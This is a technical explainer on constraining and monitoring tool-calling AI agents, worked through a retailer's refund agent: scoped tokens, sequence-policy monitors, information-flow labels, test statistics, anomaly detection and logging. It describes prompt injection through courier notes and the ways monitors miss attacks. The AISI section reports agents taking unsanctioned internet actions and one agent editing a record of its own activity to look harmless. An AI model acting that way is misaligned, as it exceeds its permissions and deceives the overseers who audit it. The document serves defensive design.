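Payments can also be delayed. Holding refunds for an hour would give staff time to cancel a suspicious batch, though customers would get their money later. Messages can be delayed only briefly before they stop being useful. Reads can't be delayed this way, because the agent has the data as soon as the server returns it.

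Separate backups protect against mistakes that a delay doesn't cover, such as overwriting records without deleting them. The agent's credentials must not work on the backup system, and the retailer has to test that it can restore the copies. A nightly backup leaves up to 24 hours of orders unprotected. More frequent copies shorten that window but cost more to store.

Keeping deleted data can conflict with the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay" when a person makes a valid request, and normally to tell that person within a month what they have done. A 48-hour hold is much easier to reconcile with that duty than backups kept for years. During the hold, the retailer can block all ordinary use of the data. It can also keep a list of erased account numbers and delete those accounts again whenever it restores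 an old backup.

Another approach is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure, which makes every copy unreadable at once. This fulfills the request quickly, but destroying a key by mistake is just as permanent as deleting the data by mistake, so the endpoint that destroys keys then needs the delay and the confirmation.

### The refund agent's worst case

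Suppose the agent starts with a broad "support" token that lasts an hour and the servers accept one call per second, which allows 3,600 calls. The middle column below shows the worst result if the agent called one endpoint for the whole hour. The last column shows the worst result of one refund case after the retailer adds the limits.

| Endpoint | Broad token, one hour | Limited token, one case |
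|---|---|---|
| Read customer | 3,600 customers' details | Customer 1042's email address |
| Read order | 3,600 orders | Order 5518 |
| Issue refund | $360,000 | $40 |
| Send message | 3,600 emails to any address | Three emails to customer 1042 |
| Delete customer | 3,600 accounts lost | None |

The two identity and eligibility checks do no damage in either case. If a customer had asked to close her account, the agent would receive a different token, and at worst it would mistakenly close that one account, which staff could reverse for 48 hours.

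The limits also have to work when many cases go wrong together, as they might after a faulty model update. With 1,000 cases a day at $40 each, improper refunds could reach $40,000. If legitimate refunds usually total about $12,000 a day, a daily cap of $15,000 would reduce the worst daily loss to $15,000. Without any of these limits, the agent could pay out $8.64 million in a day if the retailer had that much in its account.

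These figures depend on the authorization server and the endpoints working correctly. The authorization server also becomes a more valuable target, because someone who controlled it could issue any token. But the retailer can review and test this software in the ordinary way, which it can't do with the model's choices.

A customer who lies about a broken kettle, for example, can still cause the $40 loss. The agent also can't email a courier unless the retailer adds approved couriers to the permitted recipients. A limit on the message call could then restrict the recipient and the length of the text, but couldn't detect whether the text came from a private record the agent read two calls earlier.

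## Enforcing rules over whole call sequences

To keep a private record out of an email, the retailer needs a stateful reference monitor. This software runs between the model and the API, stores the agent's earlier calls, and checks each new call against them. A rule that depends on earlier calls is called a sequence policy. The agent has no permission to change the monitor's rules, so hostile text in a delivery note can influence which call the model proposes but not which calls the rules allow.

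*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the monitor handles a proposed call *t*. It holds the call back and works out which state the call would lead to from the current state *s*:

s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the rules allow s′, the monitor releases the call and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise, it blocks the call, keeps *s*, and returns an error with the reason so that the agent can try something else.

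### A state machine for refunds

Suppose the retailer wants to enforce three rules: no refund before both checks succeed, one refund per order, and no message to an outside address after the agent has read confidential data. For each order, the monitor stores four yes-or-no facts, all initially "no": verified, eligible, paid, and private data read.

| Call | Allowed when | What changes |
|---|---|---|
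| Verify identity | Always | Verified becomes "yes" if the customer passes |
| Check refund eligibility | Always | Eligible becomes "yes" if the order qualifies |
| Read customer or read order | Always | Private data read becomes "yes" |
| Issue refund | Verified and eligible are "yes", paid is "no" | Paid becomes "yes" |
| Message to the customer | Always | Nothing |
| Message to anyone else | Private data read is "no" | Nothing |
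| Delete customer | Never in a refund case | Nothing |

Here is an ordinary refund for the broken kettle, with the state after each call.

| Call | Verified | Eligible | Paid | Private data read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Read customer 1042 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Read order 5518 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Check eligibility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
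| 5. Issue refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Email customer 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The monitor allows all six calls. If the agent had addressed the sixth call to the former flatmate, the monitor would have blocked the email because private data read is "yes", and the customer's new address would have stayed private. If the agent had skipped the fourth call, the monitor would have blocked the refund.

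A reviewer can check these seven rows instead of reading all 117,649 possible sequences. If both checks succeed and all messages go to the customer, the table allows 18,765 of those sequences, none of which contains a second refund or a refund before both checks.

The monitor has to record the payment before it releases the refund call, because the reply may never arrive. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses this approach for single-use permissions, which are used up even if the attempt fails. This prevents a second payment after a timeout, but if the refund never reached the server, the orchestration must retry it with the original idempotency key or staff must help.

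### Where the monitor keeps its state

If the monitor stores these facts with the conversation, a customer can close the chat, open another and get a second refund, because "paid" resets to "no". The retailer should store "paid" with the order instead. As with the spending limits, the monitor has to process simultaneous requests one at a time, which Shivakumar and colleagues assume in their proofs.

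Deciding where to store the "private data read" flag is harder. The agent might save a customer's address in its long-term memory and retrieve it in a later conversation, where it hasn't read any customer record. It might also pass the address to a second agent that sends emails. In both cases, the flag has to be saved and passed along with the data.

A monitor also can't apply its rules to calls it doesn't observe, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. If the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, one tool call can hide many API calls. And if the agent sends data to another company, the retailer's monitor has no record of what that company's agents do with it.

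However, a single monitor in front of several services can enforce limits that span them. If one company's API applies discounts and another's applies vouchers, neither API can enforce a 40% limit on the total reduction. A monitor that observes both can add up the reductions and block the call that would exceed the limit.

### Why a monitor can't make something happen

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider analyzed monitors of this kind, which he called security automata. A security automaton follows a run step by step and stops it at the first step that breaks a rule. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. "No refund before the eligibility check" is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a particular call, which the monitor can block.

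"Every refunded customer gets a confirmation" is a liveness property, meaning it requires something good to happen eventually. After the fifth call in the example, the agent has paid but hasn't sent the email. It hasn't broken the rule, because the email could be its next call. If the agent stops there, the customer never gets a confirmation, but a monitor has no forbidden call to block. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *Sapien*, a monitor developed at Google. If hostile text persuades an agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no unauthorized call, so Sapien doesn't intervene.

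A monitor can get closer to a guarantee by requiring the agent to get permission before ending the run. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lets developers write rules about what must follow a call. The agent then can't finish normally while a confirmation is outstanding, though the run can still end in an error. For the refund agent, it's simpler to have ordinary code send the confirmation whenever a refund succeeds.

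### Writing the rules

The refund table doesn't stop an agent from reading an order before verifying anyone's identity and revealing the order's contents in the chat. The monitor never checks the chat reply because it isn't a tool call. Kamath and colleagues describe a retail agent that made this mistake even though a second model was checking its actions against the store's policy. The retailer can close the gap by allowing reads only after verification, but someone has to notice it first, because the monitor can enforce only the rules that people have written.

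Policy languages make such rules easier to write and review. *AgentSpec* (2025) gives each rule a triggering event, conditions, and a response, such as asking a person to confirm. Agent-C adds time. Its rule for the eligibility check, in simplified form, is

for every time t: if call(t) = refund, then there is an earlier time t′ < t with call(t′) = check and result(t′) = yes.

Agent-C adds each proposed call to the history and checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the run could no longer satisfy every rule, the model has to generate a different call.

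Some rules also need facts that aren't in the history. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Store policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the store's records and blocked the refund.

Sapien describes the permitted sequences as a pattern. For the kettle, leaving out the reads, it might be

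(verify ‖ check) · refund · message

where ‖ means "in either order" and · means "then". Sapien turns the pattern into a state machine much like the one above. It can also require an argument to match an earlier result, so that the refund equals the amount the eligibility check approved.

Even small edits to the rules can have unexpected effects, as in this refund version of an example from Shivakumar and colleagues. An agent has two one-use permissions, the first for refunding a toaster and the second for refunding a kettle, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent refunds the kettle first, it uses up the wider permission, and the toaster refund fails. The agent could also refund the kettle twice. Agenra can check whether a revision preserves every sequence that worked before. In a test of 51 revisions,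 this check approved all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't.

### Policies written by a model

A general assistant handles too many kinds of tasks for people to write a policy for each one, so Sapien has a model write a new policy for every request. That model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, which keeps hostile text in emails or web pages from influencing it. It can still misunderstand the request. In one test, a policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the monitor blocked legitimate work.

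Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the policy during the run as the agent learns more. Progent's rules cover single calls, so the revisions are what make them depend on earlier results. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. An SMT solver checks this condition, and anything that widens the policy needs approval. Only 6% of updates in their tests did.

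*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates a policy. Requiring approval for wider permissions addresses this objection only if the approver is careful. In Progent's main tests, the software automatically approved every expansion of permissions to simulate a careless user.

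Sapien and Progent both assume that the user is honest, but a refund agent's user is a customer, who might ask for two refunds on one kettle. A policy written to match that request could allow both. The retailer should write the refund rules itself and allow a model only to tighten them. Progent supports this with general policies that a task's own policy can't override.

### Labels that follow the data

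The state machine blocks the email that reveals the customer's address, but it also blocks a harmless one asking the flatmate to hand the kettle to a courier. It records that the agent has read private data, but not whether the email contains that data.

Information-flow control attaches labels to the data itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. One kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. Text derived from two pieces, *x* and *y*, gets the readers they have in common:

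readers(text) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the customer, the flatmate and the staff may all read that the kettle is due for collection, but only the customer and the staff may read her home address. Only the customer and the staff may then read an email based on both, so the monitor stops it from being sent to the flatmate. The monitor does allow an email to him that is based only on the collection details.

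A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. A courier's delivery note is untrusted, and so is anything derived from it. FIDES can then require that the decision to make a consequential call, such as a refund, come from a context that contains only trusted data.

A tool call carries no record of which text led to it, so the safe choice is to give the model's output the combined label of the whole conversation. But once the model has read the home address, even the harmless email to the flatmate carries the stricter label, and a single delivery note makes every later refund decision untrusted.

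FIDES avoids this by hiding restricted data from the model. It stores the delivery note in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs to know whether the note mentions damage, it can ask a second model that has no tools and may answer only "yes" or "no". Hostile text in the note can make that answer wrong, but a "yes" or "no" can't carry an instruction to email someone.

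The retailer has to label every data source correctly. Labels also don't stop leaks through the choice of calls. An outsider who can see that the agent called the refund endpoint can infer, without reading any labeled data, that the order was eligible. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many ordinary calls.

Labels and sequence rules work well together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) stores earlier events as a graph and uses logical rules to trace where data came from. In one example, its monitor blocks an email because the email's contents derive from both untrusted and secret data.

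### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, a planning model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any untrusted content. For the kettle, the program might verify the customer, read the order, check eligibility, issue the refund if the answer is "yes", and email the customer. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts any details the program needs. An instruction in the delivery note can't add a deletion to the program, because the planning model never reads the note.

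*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that separating the models stops an attacker from adding calls but not from changing the values passed to them. If the program takes the recipient's address from the delivery note, an attacker can put his own address there and receive the planned email. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its origin and checks the tags before a call.

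This design suits requests whose steps are clear from the start. It can't handle "do whatever this email asks", because the steps depend on text the planning model hasn't read. A plan can still include branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a screen, using plans that check conditions such as whether a login page is showing. But the planner has to write each branch in advance, and an attacker who controls the page may be able to influence which one the program follows.

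### What the tests found

Three of the designs were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with attacks hidden in the data. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. The arrows show how results changed when the protection was added to the agent.

| Design | Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
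| Agent-C | τ-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, four 2026 models | 100% → 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% → 35% | Within 4% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | About 82% → 52% |

The attack figures for Progent and Sapien aren't comparable. Shi and colleagues counted how often fixed attacks worked against GPT-4o, which resisted most of them on its own. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence that achieved the attacker's goal. The second test is much harder and better suits an endpoint that must stay safe whatever the model does.

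On Toolathlon, Sapien stopped 65% of attacks, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. Most of the attacks it missed used permitted calls with harmful content. For example, an attacker might change a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a file the agent was supposed to write. A sequence policy can miss this because the order of calls is correct. Judging the text requires another model, which hostile text could also deceive.

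Agent-C's agents followed the rules in every run, but Kamath and colleagues measured this against the same store policies they had written into the monitor, so the result shows that the monitor works but not that its rules are complete. They also counted a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules, so part of the gain in completed tasks may come from preventing violations that would have disqualified a run. The attack test had only 17 retail cases.

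In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent using those rules scored the same as one using the handwritten rules. This result is encouraging for companies without specialists, but the experiment covered only one policy and one small agent model.

FIDES reduced task completion the most. The test also favored its labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A retailer would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. Hiding data in variables limited the loss. An agent that used labels without hiding anything completed 20% of the Slack tasks, compared with 48% for FIDES and 93% for an unprotected agent.

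Better planning can recover some of the lost work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, told the agent about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. Without human help, their agent completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It also needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. The agent can ask a person to approve a document instead of each action that follows from it, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

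Most of Sapien's added time comes from writing a policy for each request. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, while checks in ordinary code took less than a millisecond per call. A retailer that writes its refund rules once would avoid nearly all of this delay. With an open Qwen model, Agent-C took 44% longer than an unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES's extra model calls add delay and cost, but they didn't measure how much.

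### A fixed workflow with a model inside it

The retailer could also keep its scripted client and use a model only to fill in the steps. The model would find the order number in the complaint, classify the problem and write the email, while code would set the sequence of calls. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* places such systems at level 1 of its scale. At level 2, a model chooses between branches at fixed points. At both levels, designers can find every point where untrusted data might reach a sensitive tool. An agent that chooses its calls freely is at level 3, where tracing such data is "almost intractable" in general.

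A fixed workflow can also make a required call happen, which a monitor can't. After a successful refund, for example, the code sends the confirmation email, so the model can't skip it. The email's text still needs checking because the model writes it.

The retailer can no longer automate cases that nobody planned for. If the workflow has no branch for a gift that someone else is holding, it can't arrange for a courier to collect the kettle from the flatmate. Developers can add that branch, but staff will still have to handle other unusual cases. If the workflow covered 900 of the 1,000 daily cases, the remaining 100 would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day at ten minutes each.

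That tradeoff is often worthwhile for refunds, because most cases follow the same few steps, a mistake costs money, and an unusual case can wait for a person. It is a poor fit for finding out why a parcel went missing, because each answer determines what to look up next.

The retailer can combine the two by giving a free agent one "process refund" tool that runs the whole fixed sequence. The agent can investigate the complaint in any order and choose when to start the refund, but it can't skip or rearrange the refund steps. The retailer still needs a monitor for the agent's other calls, especially reads and messages. The tests of Agent-C, Progent, Sapien and FIDES didn't compare them with a fixed workflow, so the retailer would have to try both approaches on its own past cases to find out how much useful work the free agent adds.

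## Testing and monitoring agents that take a different path each time

The retailer can test its agent on past cases before release, but a passing test is weaker evidence than it would be for a scripted client, because it shows only that the agent can produce one acceptable sequence. If the agent skipped the eligibility check in 2% of runs, a single test would miss the problem 98% of the time. The three controls for agents in NIST's draft include neither testing nor monitoring, so the retailer has to decide how many runs it needs and what to check in them.

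### Checking properties of the calls

Tests of conventional programs often compare the output with a stored correct answer. An agent words its messages differently each time, and it can correctly handle the same complaint by taking the steps in different orders. A test that requires the agent to verify identity first would fail a run that checks eligibility first, even though nothing went wrong.

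Hydari and Iqbal recommend separating differences in wording from differences in action. The retailer can do this by writing down properties that every acceptable run must have and checking each trace against them in ordinary code:

- No item is refunded twice.
- Both checks succeed before any refund.
- The customer, order and amount in the refund match the verified case.
- No message to anyone else contains the customer's address or phone number.
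- A refund case never includes a deletion.
- Every refunded customer has a confirmation by the end of the run.

A monitor can't enforce the last rule, but a test can check it because the run is over.

The test environment also has to produce timeouts, lost replies and hostile delivery notes, since some failures occur only under those conditions. Testers should also keep a separate count of the calls that the server or monitor blocked, which shows how much the retailer depends on its server to stop them. If the agent requests a second refund and the server refuses it, the retailer loses no money, but the agent has still broken the rule.

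### The rule of three

Suppose that each run breaks a rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean series, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. The table uses the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for small *n*.

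| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.47%. If the retailer then fixes the fault, it can't count the other 999 runs as passes for the new version, because those runs tested the old one.

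Testers can get a tighter bound from the same number of runs by focusing on the conditions that cause a failure. Suppose the agent refunds twice only after a timeout, and timeouts affect 1% of real cases. A thousand ordinary tests would include only about ten timeouts. If testers instead force a timeout in every run, and none of the 1,000 runs produces a double refund, the upper bound on double refunds is 0.3% of cases with timeouts, or 0.003% of all cases. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is at most about one double refund every three days.

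### Requests that the tests left out

The rule of three applies to production only if the test cases resemble a random sample of real requests. A tester might run 20 complaints 50 times each and report 1,000 clean runs. But if failures depend on a complaint's wording rather than on chance, the test has covered only 20 cases, and as many as 14% of complaints could fail every time. Running 1,000 different complaints once each would give a better estimate of the overall failure rate.

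A small gap in coverage can also outweigh everything the tests have established. Suppose that 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, such as gifts with two email addresses on the order. If the agent mishandled all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.98 × 0.3% + 2% ≈ 2.3%,

or about 230 failures a day at 10,000 tasks.

Sampling test cases at random from last month's complaints reduces this problem, but next month's complaints may concern a new product or a changed returns policy. Attackers look for the requests the agent is most likely to get wrong, and no random sample represents those. The retailer therefore needs separate attack tests, as well as limits that hold when an attack succeeds.

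### Unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations, in ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge (AISI, *Incident Report*). A handful of runs could easily have missed this behavior. The runs used seven models and two versions of a simulated network. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters, so the results don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

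Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. At a rate of 8.2%, five runs have a 65% chance of all being clean, and ten runs have a 43% chance.

The 8.2% figure combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. AISI ran it 43 times, so its rate was 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, in 35 runs, and the remaining five models accounted for none in a combined 44 runs.

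Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and reused. To keep its own runs independent, the retailer should reset its test database, the agent's memory and any shared files between runs.

AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding some.

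### Why agents weaken API anomaly detection

Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes detectors that build a baseline for each identity, such as a person, device or service. One type learns the order of each identity's events and raises an alert when the next event isn't among the most likely. Such detectors can catch someone misusing valid credentials, even if no single request matches a known attack.

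This method works well for a scripted client. After the eligibility check, the retailer's script either issues a refund or sends a message. If its account reads another customer's record instead, the detector can flag that call immediately.

An agent has many more legitimate next calls, and they vary even when it repeats the same task. If 5% of 1,000 proper cases a day followed a call sequence the detector had never recorded, it would raise 50 false alarms a day. The retailer could make the detector tolerate more unfamiliar sequences, but it might then also accept a refund issued before the eligibility check, which differs from a proper run only in the order of two calls.

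Harmless agents already set off behavioral detectors on ordinary computers. The security company Sophos examined a week of data from Windows machines in June 2026 and found that AI agents were triggering its blocking rules, especially those for access to stored credentials, through activity it did not consider malicious.

An agent's normal behavior also changes over time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But updates can hide a fault. If a new model starts skipping the eligibility check in 2% of runs and nobody notices, the next baseline will include those runs as normal.

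Some simplifications that help people read traffic data also remove evidence of a fault. Cloudflare's *Sequence Analytics*, part of a commercial API security service, combines successive requests to the same operation into one. If an agent refunds a customer twice in a row, the sequence looks the same as if it had made one refund. The retailer would have to find the second refund in its own records.

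### Ten harmful sequences in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful sequences are rare. If ten of one million call sequences were harmful, a detector that catches 99% of harmful sequences and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch about ten harmful sequences and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

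Only about one alert in 1,000 is correct. At 10,000 sequences a day, staff would review about 100 alerts and find a harmful sequence about once every ten days. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 harmless sequences.

Published tests usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful runs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used a test set in which 8.1% of coding-agent runs contained a violation, a rate it describes as realistic. At that rate, about 90% of the alerts from the same hypothetical detector would be correct. A retailer that relied on such a figure would badly underestimate the work of reviewing alerts if violations were much rarer in its own traffic.

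### Detectors tested on agents' calls

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested which information a detector needs to identify attacks. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. One that analyzed the text of the arguments and responses scored 0.92, and the best version reached 0.975.

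Subtle changes were still hard to detect. In one test, the 0.92 detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Refunding customer 1024 instead of 1042 would be an argument-only change.

Zavrak also found that testing a detector on sessions from the same tasks it was trained on can make it look much better than it is. This overlap raised the score of the detector without the text from 0.64 to 0.90, apparently because it had learned which tools each task uses. The retailer should therefore test a detector on kinds of complaints that it wasn't trained on.

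Another approach compares a run with the agent's purpose instead of its past behavior. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) gave a monitoring model a profile of the agent's permitted tasks, tools and data. They tested it on about 10,500 AgentDojo runs and checked the executed calls and final state to determine which attacks had succeeded. The monitor's AUROC was 0.84 with the trace alone, 0.90 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.95 with the profile. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, scored 0.91 but raised fewer false alarms at the standard threshold.

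That test provides little evidence about ordinary traffic, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack. Most of the runs counted as harmless contained a failed attack.

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) shows that training a detector mostly on attacks can cause it to flag benign workflows. The trained model labeled ten of 15 benign workflows malicious, including one that only queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it. It labeled the other five "suspicious".

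The table converts the results into false alarms per million harmless sequences, assuming the rates stay the same in production. The rates for the two AgentDojo monitors are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, best version | 93% | 7.1% | 71,000 |
| Copty and colleagues, with profile | 93% | About 9% | About 90,000 |
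| AlignmentCheck | 91% | About 1.2% | About 12,000 |
| Del Rosario | 60% | 67% | 667,000 |

All these rates are far above the one in 100,000 needed in the example. Del Rosario's figure is also very uncertain, since it comes from only 15 benign traces.

Detectors can miss failures in runs that otherwise succeed. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often overlooked redundant actions when the agent reached its goal, though a model trained for detection did better. A duplicate refund is an example of a redundant action.

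An alert also has to arrive in time. Felicia and colleagues tested a set of 847 text-matching rules that caught 86% of violations, but more than three-quarters of the alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. When the rules flagged a run that contained a violation, the alert came within three steps after the violation began only 23% of the time, no better than random timing. For a detector that analyzed meaning, the figure was 89%. Zavrak's detector analyzes a session only after it ends, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop a payment.

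The retailer should search its records directly for known failures. A query for items with two refunds finds double payments without estimating what is normal, so it produces almost no false alarms. Anomaly detection is more useful for failures that nobody has written a rule for. Limiting its alerts to cases that involve sensitive endpoints would give staff fewer harmless cases to review.

### What a log has to contain

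When an alert turns out to be real, investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did and why the servers allowed it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the whole path, because the final answer often doesn't show where a run went wrong. For each call, the retailer's log should contain the following.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| User | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Agent and the service running it | Which software sent the request? |
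| Model version, settings and any seed | Which model produced the call? |
| Complete model input | Which text could have influenced it? |
| Model output and final arguments | Did the orchestration change the call? |
| Result, time and any retries | What took effect, and how often? |
| Policy decision and rule version | Why did the monitor allow or block it? |

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends recording the person, the agent and the running software separately in every authorization log. If all three appear as "support", an investigator can't tell whether customer 1042's refund came from her own case or from someone else's.

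A complete log contains confidential data, since the model's input includes addresses and private messages. The retailer has to delete old entries on a schedule and restrict who can read the log. The agent must not be able to edit the log. In the AISI incident, an agent was challenged and then changed a record of its earlier public activity to look harmless.

### Replaying a run

An engineer can investigate a skipped eligibility check by sending the saved input back to the same model. When the model makes an API call, the test software returns the recorded response instead of contacting the live endpoint, so the replay can't pay anyone again. The engineer can then remove the delivery note or restore an old tool description to see whether the agent still skips the check.

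One replay may not reproduce the failure. If the agent skips the check 2% of the time from that point, it takes about 150 replays (3/0.02, by the rule of three) to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A saved seed can help, but a retailer that rents its model can't recreate the provider's server traffic, and the provider may have withdrawn that model version.

Recorded responses also cover only the calls made in the original run. If, during replay, the agent reads a record it didn't read originally, the log contains no response for that call. The engineer can stop the replay there or supply a simulated response, which makes the result depend partly on the simulation.

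Replaying recorded calls through the monitor is more exact because it doesn't need the model. Before adding a rule, the retailer can apply it to last month's calls and count how many legitimate ones it would have blocked. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after receiving the error from a blocked call.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools and software that produced it. The retailer should repeat its tests after any of these changes:

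- a new model version or new sampling settings
- edited instructions, tool descriptions or policy documents
- a tool added, removed or given wider permissions
- a different response format from an endpoint
- new rules for parsing, retries or memory

Changing one tool can affect how the agent calls the others, because the model reads all the descriptions together. If a developer renames "check eligibility" to "preview refund", the agent may start treating that step as optional, even though the refund tool hasn't changed.

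A small daily test can catch large changes that the provider doesn't announce. A test of 150 runs has a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, but only a 36% chance of detecting one that occurs in 0.3% of runs, so the retailer still needs a larger test before it adopts a new model.

An agent's permissions also need review when it gets a new model. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledged that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Old test cases may not cover the routes a more capable model finds.

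The retailer doesn't have to repeat its tests of the monitor's code when only the model changes. The refund state machine has four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 possible states, and seven types of call, so a tester can try all 112 combinations. The results remain valid until someone changes the rules or the code that enforces them.
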